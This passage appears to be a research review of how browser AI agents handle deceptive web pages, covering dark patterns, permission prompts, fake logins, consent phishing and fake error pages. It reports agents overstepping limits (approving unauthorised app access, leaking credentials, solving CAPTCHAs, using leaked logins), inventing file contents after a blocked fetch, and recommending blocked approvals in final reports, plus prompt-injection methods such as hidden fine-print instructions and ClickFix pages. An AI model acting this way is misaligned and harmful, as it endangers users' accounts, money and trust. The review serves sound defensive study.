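*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study the motive without relying on written reasoning. In its tasks, the agent had to grant a permission, such as access to photos or a location, and could choose a minimal option, a broader one or a refusal. On a neutral page, OpenAI's GPT6-Luna chose the minimal permission 88% of the time. When the page preselected the broader one, that rate fell to 46%. When the page preselected refusal, which would have stopped the task, GPT6-Luna still chose correctly 90% of the time.

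GPT6-Luna therefore overrode the default that interfered with its task but often accepted the one that disadvantaged only the user. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the larger of the study's two Qwen models, behaved similarly. This looks more like a strong preference for finishing the task than carelessness, and it explains why task success is a poor measure of safety. When the page both preselected and emphasised the broader permission, three models completed 98% to 100% of the tasks but chose the right permission in only 12% to 40%.

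The clearest evidence of misjudged choices comes from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in nine mock marketplaces. Each task had exactly one best product and came in two versions with the same products and prices. In one version, the marketplace also used eight common selling methods, including sponsored placement and fees that appear late. Agents from five model families, all running on Browser Use, bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% of the time in the version with the selling methods.

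Li and colleagues found three recurring errors:

- The agents stopped searching too early. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position, the number of runs in which the agent bought it rose from none to 48 out of 60.
- They invented priorities. Given two equally important preferences, they usually bought the product that was best on whichever preference the user had mentioned first.
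- They decided before settling important facts, such as the full price.

None of these failures is a response to an obstacle, and no pop-up handler would prevent them. They also don't require an attacker, since the marketplaces Li and colleagues describe work as their owners intend. A failure means only that the agent bought a product that wasn't the best, so the user's loss could be small.

### Do more capable models resist better?

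Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning can make agents more susceptible to manipulative page designs, known as dark patterns. The share of dark patterns that worked on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 38.5% to 73.7% as the model's size increased from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised its share from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made little difference for OpenAI's o3.

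Some of this increase probably reflects greater competence rather than greater gullibility. Ersoy and colleagues' recordings show that an agent can avoid a dark pattern by getting stuck before reaching it, and the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. This explanation fits Gemini less well, because its task success rose proportionally less than its failures on dark patterns did.

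*CAVEAT* found that capability helps, at least among recent OpenAI models. In its general shop with the selling methods switched on, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning. GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. At high reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that greater capability protected models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the improvement in *CAVEAT* begins with GPT-5.5. Older models may have been more likely to give weight to an advertisement when they reasoned more, while newer ones may use the extra reasoning to check it. The tests differ too much to confirm this, and nobody seems to have run the latest models on *DECEPTICON*.

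Even GPT-5.6-Sol's improvement disappeared in a larger shop with 2,112 products. At a high level of reasoning, it bought the best product in 90% of runs with the selling methods off, and in none of 50 runs with them on. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. This is some of the strongest evidence of uniform behaviour in these studies, although it comes from five tasks, one model and one framework.

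In *Visual Authority Drift*, the more capable model gained most from simple advice. When Wang, Luo and colleagues told the agents to work out the minimum permission and check their choice against it, GPT6-Luna chose correctly in 98% to 100% of runs on pages that favoured the broader permission. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did so in 26% to 38%. GPT6-Luna could evidently tell which permission the task needed but often didn't check unless told to. In tasks that required two permissions at once, GPT6-Luna got both right 80% of the time on the most manipulative pages, with or without the instruction to check.

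## What do agents do when asked to log in or approve access?

Mistakes on login pages and approval screens can do more harm than mistakes on cookie banners or sales pop-ups, because logins and approvals control who gets into an account. An agent that types a password into a fake login page lets the page's owner use the account later. An agent that works in the user's browser may already be signed in, so it can act on an account without a password.

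Access that an agent approves can also outlast its task. When a website asks whether another company's app may use an account, pressing "Allow" gives the app its own access, often through a standard called OAuth. Criminals exploited this before agents existed, in attacks called "consent phishing". The attacker registers an app and lures people into approving it on the provider's genuine screen, so checking the web address doesn't help.

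### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on another party's instruction. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could name the compiler's output file. Anyone who entered the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite it, because nothing checked whether the compiler's permission was meant to apply to file names supplied by users.

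A browser agent can also use the user's signed-in session to approve something a web page chose. The service receives a valid request from a signed-in user and can't tell who chose its contents. Websites' standard defences against forged requests don't stop this, because they check that a request came through the site's own form, and the agent uses that form.

### Approving access that nobody asked for

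In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured how often agents running on Browser Use 0.13.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 took unauthorised actions. The attacker controlled only some text on a page that the agent read. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and the unauthorised action was to approve an outside app's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding set-up tasks, and the unauthorised action was to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends information about events in an account.

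Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). It went through in none of the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the attack text. This comparison is weaker for approvals, because the harmless page had no link to the approval screen. The 20 harmless webhook runs are a fairer test, because their page kept its link to the settings.

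Hossen also told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of 10 attacks still succeeded, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction, and a difference that small could be chance. On another version of the test site, which labelled the parties' roles, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded with the same instruction. A developer who had tested only that version would have thought the instruction was a strong defence.

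The two models differed when the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another. Haiku approved the wrong account in all 5 runs. GPT-5.5 didn't approve it in any of 8 runs, and explained that the accounts didn't match. However, when the user hadn't mentioned approvals at all, GPT-5.5 approved the request every time.

The unbroken run of 73 comes from two models, one framework and one attack text per scenario, so it may overstate how uniformly agents behave. In smaller tests on the labelled site, an older model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A different attack text reduced Haiku's approvals there from 10 in 10 to 4 in 10.

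### A check at the receiving service

Hossen proposes taking the final decision away from the model. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named app to one named account. It then rejects any request that isn't on the list. A web page can't change the list, because the service already has it when the agent opens the page.

In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent sent the unauthorised request. Some agents tried again, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In 73 other runs, the user had asked for the action by name, and it went through every time.

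The check stopped the action, but the agents were still misled. In 49 of the 53 blocked approval runs, the agent's final report told the user to approve the request. A user who took that advice would complete the attack by hand. Hossen therefore recommends that users hear about the rejection directly, not through the agent's summary.

These results come from a purpose-built test site with no login. Unlike the test site, a real service might ask for a password again before an approval or require an administrator's consent. The test site also received the list of authorised actions directly and did not have to determine whether its visitor was an agent. A real service would need a secure way to identify agents and obtain that list.

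Writing the list is also difficult. Hossen either wrote it by hand or used software that recognised only two fixed ways of phrasing a task. Software that interpreted ordinary requests would sometimes get the list wrong, and the service would then block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user didn't. The check also rejects vague requests on purpose, so someone who says "finish the set-up" would have to specify the webhook address.

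### Fake login pages

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would log in to a fake page while doing ordinary tasks, such as comparing information. The researchers used copies of 80 real web pages, 1,175 tasks and invented personal data. With Browser Use and four models, the agents entered the fake login process in 93% of runs and typed in sensitive information in 86%. The researchers prepared the pages without knowing what the user would ask for, whereas attacks in the earlier pop-up study became much less effective without that knowledge.

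Defences in the user's request or the system prompt reduced the leaks, as did checking the agent's actions, but none of these stopped the leaks completely. The four models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about the newest models.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including several newer ones, on deceptive and genuine logins. In one setting, the user told the agent to sign in at a particular address. In the other, the agent had the user's account details while it sorted an inbox, and nobody asked it to sign in. The table shows results for six of the models. "Leaked" means the agent sent account information to an unsafe destination, and "not done" means it submitted nothing on a genuine page.

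| Model | Told to sign in: leaked | Told to sign in: genuine login not done | Sorting inbox: leaked | Sorting inbox: genuine request not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
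| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked most often when told to sign in, at 76.7%. Every model leaked less while sorting the inbox, largely because it did less overall. Opus 4.8, for example, leaked in 1.8% of those runs but left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone.

In one-eighth of the deceptive cases, the website's address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so someone on the network could have read the password. When told to sign in, Opus leaked in 90.6% of these cases. Excluding them would lower its overall leak rate from 31.2% to about 23%.

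When agents were given the correct domain and told to check it, five of the seven models leaked less and completed more genuine logins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. However, agents that made this check often compared only the site's name and ignored the missing encryption, though ordinary software could check both.

An agent can avoid the fake page and still fail to complete the user's task. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents deceptive messages about real outstanding tasks, along with a trustworthy way to find the genuine site. Depending on the model, agents signed in to the genuine site without leaking anything in 0% to 27.7% of runs. Opus never leaked anything in this test, but it also never reached the genuine site.

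### Forms and fine print

Agents can also give away sensitive information on pages other than login pages. The fine-print study, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), tested six agents on 39 tasks, using altered copies of real websites, including those of airlines, health services and government offices. The agents had a fictional person's details and an instruction to be careful with privacy. One agent was OpenAI's Operator, which ran on its own software, and the other five were models running on Browser Use. The study also tested 39 people, each on six tasks.

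The table covers two of the six manipulations. In one, a privacy policy contained harmful instructions. In the other, a form had a field for sensitive information that the task didn't need, such as a credit score for a flight booking.

| Agent | Harmful fine print succeeded | Gave unneeded sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% |
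| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% |
| People | 90% | 74% |

Operator's rates are low partly because it often failed its tasks. It completed only 49% of those with the altered policy and 33% with the extra field. Claude gave unneeded information about three times as often as the other four models on Browser Use, so the difference must come from the model rather than the framework.

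People did worse than most agents, but the fine-print figures measure different things. An agent failed if it carried out the instructions hidden in the policy, while a person failed by agreeing to the policy and then entering the sensitive information requested. People may also have been less careful because the personal details weren't their own. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that 38 of the 39 people accepted the harmful policy, so asking users to supervise agents wouldn't reliably catch such a policy.

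As with dark patterns, agents sometimes recognise a scam and give it the information anyway. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, built 91 scam sites and sent four models to them. Without privacy guidance, the agents gave away critical data, such as a card number or password, in 72.7% of sessions. When told to stop and consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything, they still did so in 49.4%. In the sessions where agents given this instruction voiced suspicion, the rate was 35.9%. Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence has to intercept the submission itself, because waiting for the agent to express doubt isn't enough.

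### Do some frameworks protect better?

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on three frameworks, Browser Use, Skyvern and LiteWebAgent. The agents entered the fake login process in 84% to 94% of runs and gave away information in 68% to 89%. The frameworks differed mainly in how reliably an agent completed the form, so some agents gave away nothing only because they failed to fill it in.

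Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, ran GPT-4o on five frameworks with default settings and tested them on 500 tasks with deceptive content. Attack success rates fell in an even narrower range, from 63% to 72%. On average, agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant trials and disclosed sensitive data, such as card numbers, in 56.4%.

Three of the frameworks had safety warnings in their prompts, but they did about as badly as the others. Agent-E's prompt, for example, warns about login requests, yet attacks on it succeeded 71% of the time. Agent-E had fallen for the fewest dark patterns in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment with the same model, so a framework that looks safe in one test may not be safe in another.

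Wu, Hong and colleagues propose a separate module that checks each action the agent plans against the user's goal and known facts before the agent takes it. The module reduced the success of attacks by up to 78.1% on average and made the agents 7.7% slower. It works with different frameworks.

### Why newer agents protect passwords better than money

The most encouraging results come from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and tested six models on them with the same framework and a short, neutral prompt. Depending on the model, agents went through with the scam 11% to 35% of the time. Agents completed 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

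That 2% is hard to reconcile with the leak rates in *CredLeakBench*. Differences in the models tested don't explain the gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It fell for 6% of the password scams in *ScamWorld* but leaked credentials in 49.9% of deceptive runs in *CredLeakBench* when told to sign in.

The warning signs probably explain much of the difference. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave every scam site a clear sign of fraud that appeared before the agent's last step. In *CredLeakBench*, the sign was often just a wrong address or an insecure connection, and the user had told the agent to sign in there. Agents seem to judge a site mainly by what is on the page. In *ScamWorld*, hiding the web address from three of the models had little effect, and only 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. If agents do judge sites this way, they are weakest against convincing copies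 of login pages that differ from the original only in their address.

The agents in *ScamWorld* identified 97% of the scam sites when asked whether a site was legitimate. Adding a one-sentence warning to an ordinary task cut the rate of successful scams by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, and reduced the rate of completed tasks on genuine sites by 3 points.

Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. This resembles the confused deputy problem, because the agent used the user's authority to spend money for a reason that came from the website. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but reached opposite decisions.

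### How products hand over logins

Some products now keep passwords away from the model altogether. 1Password for Claude, which connects a password manager to Anthropic's agent, launched on 16 July 2026, according to MacRumors (2026). Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta version for Mac users with paid plans. A login works as follows:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access.
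2. 1Password shows the user which login Claude wants, and the user approves it, chooses another or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and submits the form.
4. If the login fails, 1Password clears the password from the page before Claude looks again.

1Password says in its description of the security model that it fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with that login. This shared routine protects users and should stop many of the leaks to wrong addresses in *CredLeakBench*. But it doesn't cover payment cards or identity documents, so an agent that already has those details could still type them into a form.

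Google's agent in Chrome also asks the user first. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says users may have to confirm sensitive steps, take over the task or give permission for a sign-in. According to Google's description of the design, reported by 9to5Google, the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and Chrome checks a fixed list to decide when to ask before opening sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which sounds less certain than a check against a fixed list. Browser Use's newer instruction to stop at login pages is also less certain, because it depends on the model following it.

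Hiding the password from an agent doesn't limit what it can do once it is signed in. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves the agent's behaviour on the website to the agent product's own safeguards. Google says Gemini Spark, another of its agents, can reach every site the user is signed in to when it works through the user's own Chrome. The attack in *The Agent Clicks Approve* took place entirely within a signed-in session, so a password manager wouldn't have prevented it.

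These products also rely on users to read what they approve. 1Password treats an agent's stated reason for requesting a login as an unverified claim, but the user still sees that reason when deciding. A misled agent could give a persuasive reason, much as Hossen's agents recommended approvals that the service had just blocked. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* notes that researchers had recently tricked several AI browsers into leaking credentials, and that it is not yet clear how well the new approach resists such attacks.

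## What do agents do when a task is blocked or fails?

Besides login pages, agents may run into missing pages, rate limits or CAPTCHAs. They meet such barriers often because many site owners can't tell helpful agents from harmful bots, so they refuse, challenge or slow down any visitor that looks automated (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*). An attacker can also fake a barrier, so how agents respond to real ones matters for security.

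### How an agent recovers

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was searching for flights and typed the departure city, "SEA", into the browser's address bar by mistake. It noticed the error one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to start again.

A full recovery sequence looks like this:

1. **Detect the failure.** The page shows an error, or the last action has changed nothing.
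2. **Retry.** The agent repeats the action, perhaps after a wait or with a corrected entry.
3. **Refresh or go back.** It reloads the page or returns to an earlier one.
4. **Try another route.** It looks for a different link, runs a search or moves to another website.
5. **Ask the user.** Some barriers need something only the user has, such as a password.
6. **Stop.** The agent reports what went wrong.

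*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, sorts recovery attempts similarly, with a separate category for agents that give up or get stuck in a loop. Agents often skip steps or change their order, and the best step depends on the barrier. Waiting may help with a busy server but not with a deleted page. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed, so an agent that retries a payment may pay twice.

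Duan and colleagues found 201 errors in recordings of GPT-5 doing web tasks in August 2025. The agent recovered from 66 of them (33%) without outside help. The median recovery took three steps, and the longest took 48. Agents usually noticed an error within about one step but often took longer to correct it. Across web and desktop tasks, agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60% of tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18%, about the same as those that recovered from none (21%).

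Failed recovery can lead to three different harms:

- **Wasted computation:** the agent keeps repeating steps that can't work.
- **An unsafe workaround:** it evades a restriction, uses an unreliable source or invents an answer.
- **Acceptance of a supposed fix:** it follows a remedy that the page itself offers.

An attacker can profit most directly from a supposed fix, because the attacker chooses what the remedy does.

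### Why an agent may not stop

Suppose training gives an agent one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. Stopping at a barrier scores zero, while a workaround that succeeds one time in ten has an expected score of 0.1, so the workaround is worth trying. If an honest report of failure scored 0.2, stopping and reporting the failure would be the better choice. A penalty for forbidden workarounds could have the same effect.

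None of the studies below examined how the models were trained, so this is only a possible explanation. It does fit the earlier permissions experiment, in which GPT6-Luna usually overrode a default that would have stopped its task.

### CAPTCHAs on a live website

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam and colleagues gave five models 220 tasks on Expedia, a travel site that reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. The table shows how often each model used some of the main strategies, as a percentage of tasks.

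| Strategy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Google for another link | 43% | 100% | 95% | 61% | 77% |
| Open a link directly | 25% | 98% | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| Open a new tab | 5% | 60% | 52% | 70% | 12% |
| Switch to another website | 15% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 60% |
| Reload the page | 9% | 4% | 28% | 12% | 2% |
| Try the mobile site | 0% | 59% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

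Claude often left Expedia for another site, while o4-mini nearly always kept trying to reach it. All five models ran on Browser Use, so these differences come mainly from the models. An attacker who knew only the framework couldn't reliably predict where an agent would go next.

Anupam and colleagues conclude that o4-mini is better at getting around CAPTCHAs because it tries more strategies. But these figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and some of the searches and direct links would probably have happened without a CAPTCHA. Gemini's low figures are also hard to interpret, since Gemini failed outright on half of 100 trivia questions in another of the study's tests.

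The study's users also reported repeated failures on their own tasks. One agent failed Google's CAPTCHA five times in a row. Another got an error on Amazon's bestseller list for making too many requests. It refreshed the page and tried again to extract the list, but the error remained.

### Barriers that don't go away

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on web barriers. It includes 225 tasks on mock websites, each in three versions: no barrier, a barrier with a legitimate alternative source, and a barrier with no legitimate alternative. It also includes 180 recorded barriers from real websites. The barriers included CAPTCHAs, logins, paywalls and dead links, and retrying never removed them.

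An agent succeeded if it found a legitimate source or, where none existed, correctly reported the barrier. It failed if it broke an access rule along the way, for example by solving a CAPTCHA itself or using leaked login details. The table covers five of the 13 models, and its first four results columns are from the mock websites.

| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Honest report when no source existed | Broke an access rule | Broke a rule, real websites |
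|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 78.2% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 88.0% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 68.4% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 46.0% | 54.2% | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 17.7% |

MiniMax-3.1-Flash was the best of the 13 models on tasks without barriers but one of the worst on tasks with them, so success on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably predict how an agent handles a barrier. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly equal success with barriers, but DeepSeek found more legitimate alternatives (52.0% against 27.6%), while Claude was more likely to report that it couldn't find one.

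The mock sites were deliberately difficult. Their search results favoured pages that resembled the right source but gave a different answer. Agents succeeded more often on the recorded real barriers, averaging 63.4%, but they also broke access rules more often.

Liu and colleagues didn't tell the agents the access rules, because they expect an agent to respect a site's restrictions by default. Ignoring robots.txt, a file in which sites ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages, counts the same as using a leaked password, though it is much less serious. Browser Use's default cloud browser tries to solve CAPTCHAs automatically, so it would break these rules even if the model hadn't chosen to.

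### Loops and invented results

Agents in *AgentHeal* usually needed three to five steps when there was no barrier. When a barrier left no legitimate alternative, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took more than 37 steps on average, many of them futile retries and searches. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol took fewer than 10, so a blocked agent does not always fall into a long loop.

Attackers can also cause loops. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes an attack that kept the agent OpenOperator refreshing pages until it crashed. This wastes the user's time and money but doesn't by itself give the attacker access to anything.

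Agents can also stop too early. Woo and colleagues gave six open models temporary errors from software tools, where the right response was to repeat the request. Five of the models repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. A model can thus give up too soon at one barrier even if it persists too long at another.

An agent that neither recovers nor admits failure may invent a result. Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access and write it to a file. The agent wrote a file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. It must have made up the contents, since it never received the data. When they added software that restated the error and told the model to inform the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is small, but an invented result can be worse than a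 loop because the user may rely on it.

### False errors and fake verification pages

In a scam called ClickFix, criminals use a fake CAPTCHA, error or update to persuade website visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers as a supposed fix (Microsoft, 2026). Two security demonstrations from 2025 adapted the scam to agents.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by asking it to handle a message that seemed to come from a doctor's office. The message linked to a fake CAPTCHA page with hidden instructions. Comet clicked a button there and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test. The Hacker News reported the finding in August 2025. In the other demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, Johann Rehberger tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent followed the instructions on a fake verification page and ran a command on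 its computer, and it rarely refused.

Guardio argues that Comet should have left the CAPTCHA to the user, whereas Rehberger recommends isolating and monitoring the agent's computer. Neither post reports a success rate or a response from the company whose product or model it tested. Agents that routinely try to solve CAPTCHAs are more likely to make a click like Comet's, which would have been prevented by handing every CAPTCHA to the user. But this is only a partial defence, because ClickFix was designed to fool people.

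Most of the measured results involve tools rather than web pages. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with hostile tools, some of which returned a false error and demanded an unrelated action as the remedy. The models carried out the harmful action in an average of 39% of these false-error cases, with rates ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Tool replies that impersonated the user succeeded more often, in 46% of cases. A detection system reduced the average success rate across all the study's attacks from 40% to 29%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 57% to 49%.

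In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tested whether models obey an instruction more readily when it appears inside an error message. Four models followed the instruction in 50% of cases when it was in a false error and 16.7% when it was in a normal result. This difference is less convincing because the results varied by model. The original false error worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 but not on GPT-5.5 or Qwen3-Coder, and Qwen3-Coder followed the instruction only when it was in a normal result. By varying the error message, Patel and Pai found versions that worked on every model.

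The same attacks failed in two finished coding products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which used two of the same models. Both products flagged the instructions as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' safeguards, but note that the agents had another way to search the files and so didn't need the broken tool. They recommend keeping error codes separate from advice on what to do next, and asking the user before acting on that advice.

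This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on banners and pop-ups, which researchers have tested in controlled experiments. For fake verification pages, the clearest public results are two demonstrations on models that are now old. Broader benchmarks often don't measure the effect of blocked or failed tasks separately. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes fabricated failure messages among its attacks but doesn't report their success separately. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has a scenario in which a reported error leads to a fake verification form, but the form is one part of a longer deception. Hossen's approval experiment, which used a supposedly blocked task as its lure, is the closest to a controlled test on web pages.

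### Is it the framework or the model?

Several frameworks include ready-made recovery code. According to Woo and colleagues, Google's Agent Development Kit can retry a failed tool up to three times and prompt the model to reflect on the error. LangChain offers code for retries, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's error into a message for the model. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of this kind of recovery code and found none.

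In *AgentHeal*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 57.8% of tasks with barriers in a simple loop and 59.8% in Claude Code, and it broke access rules about equally often in both. This suggests that the agent's persistence came mostly from the model. However, this comparison covers only one model, and the two set-ups differ in much more than their recovery code. A prompt with the access rules and a checklist raised success more, to 70.7%.

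Woo and colleagues come closest to separating the software's effect from the model's. They gave models the same error and the same advice to stop and tell the user, and changed only how the software presented them. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 2% of cases when the software deleted the failed request from the conversation, and in 100% when the software kept the request and put the advice in a new message after it. For most of the other models, the presentation made little difference.

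These were tool errors, not web pages, and no study here compares a browser framework with and without its recovery code while keeping the model and the barrier the same. But the Llama result shows that a developer could change whether agents stop just by tidying their conversation history. If a framework did this by default, every agent that used it with a susceptible model could have the same problem.

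## Can one deception reach many agents?

The number of agents that one page can deceive depends on how many visit it, how many of those have the weakness it exploits, and how often the deception works on them. For example, if 10,000 agents visit a deceptive page, 4,000 of them run on the framework the attacker targeted, and the page deceives 30% of those, it deceives 1,200 agents. If it also works on the other 6,000 agents at 80% of that rate, or 24%, it deceives another 1,440.

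More than half the victims in this example use a different framework from the one the attacker studied. A deception could therefore reach many agents even if they share no routine, as long as different products have similar weaknesses. To hide the deception from people, the attacker would also have to distinguish agents from people.

### Can a website recognise an agent?

A website can collect technical details about a visitor's browser and computer and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues tested how well each kind of evidence identifies agents. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and ran seven agents on it, with 1,000 trials each. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 students did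 each task three times.

Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier to sort the visitors into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. The table shows its scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lower when the classifier misses members of a group or assigns the wrong visitors to it. For the last column, they trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

| Evidence | Same tasks as in training | New task |
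|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

Browser traits did worst mainly because three agents (Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome) had identical traits when run on the same test computer. Their traits described the computer more than the agent. No agent's traits matched a human participant's, but the participants were students using their own computers, so the difference may only reflect the experiment's setup.

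Behaviour separated the groups almost perfectly on familiar tasks, but much less well on a new one. A website owner would therefore need examples from similar tasks, or have to combine behaviour with browser traits. The classifier also needed about a minute of browsing to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence. It has no category for agents that weren't in its training data, and an update could make a familiar agent harder to recognise.

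Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Of the seven agents, these controls fully blocked only Manus, while the researchers' own classifier detected all seven. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on the same agents and website, and the researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid service. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

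*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the framework's effect because it tests three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. It also tests agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those companies' own models. Each agent visited the test site 30 times, and 30 people did the same tasks.

Behaviour on the page was enough to identify every agent and to distinguish all of them from people. Request timing, the set-up of the encrypted connection and the browser's request headers, each used alone, gave the right answer between 77% and 86% of the time. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical network traffic but behaved differently on the page.

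The three open-source frameworks used the same model, so the model can't explain the differences between them. Some of the differences in network traffic probably came from the computers the agents ran on. When Kang and colleagues removed the evidence most likely to reveal the computer or the network, their classifier still identified every agent from its behaviour. But they trained and tested the classifier on one site, with pages designed to bring out differences, and they didn't test it on later versions of the agents.

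In both experiments, agents on the same framework typed, scrolled and clicked in similar ways. But an attacker also needs them to make similar decisions, and agents that type the same way can still make opposite ones. On Browser Use, for example, different models responded to cookie banners very differently.

### Why websites want to recognise agents

Website owners have good reasons to recognise agents, such as charging AI companies for access, keeping automated visits out of their visitor statistics, and planning for extra server load. Some automated visitors are also harmful, such as bots that buy up tickets to resell or try stolen passwords. Kang and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that copy content without permission, since many AI bots ignore robots.txt files.

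Agents could make detection easier by identifying themselves. An emerging standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, so that other visitors can't easily impersonate it. But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't do it. Site owners who want to know about every automated visitor therefore still need a way to detect those that don't identify themselves.

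Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, warned that a malicious website could recognise agents and show them different content from what people see. Neither of the two recognition experiments tested whether this would make a deception more effective. It would mainly make the deception harder for people to notice, and a misleading page can deceive agents even if people see the same content.

### Does the same weakness appear in different products?

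Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website's page from reading or changing another's, even when one page is embedded in the other. An advertisement on an email site, for example, can't read the emails beside it. An agent that reads everything on the screen and can type into the page can weaken this protection, because it may carry information from one website to another.

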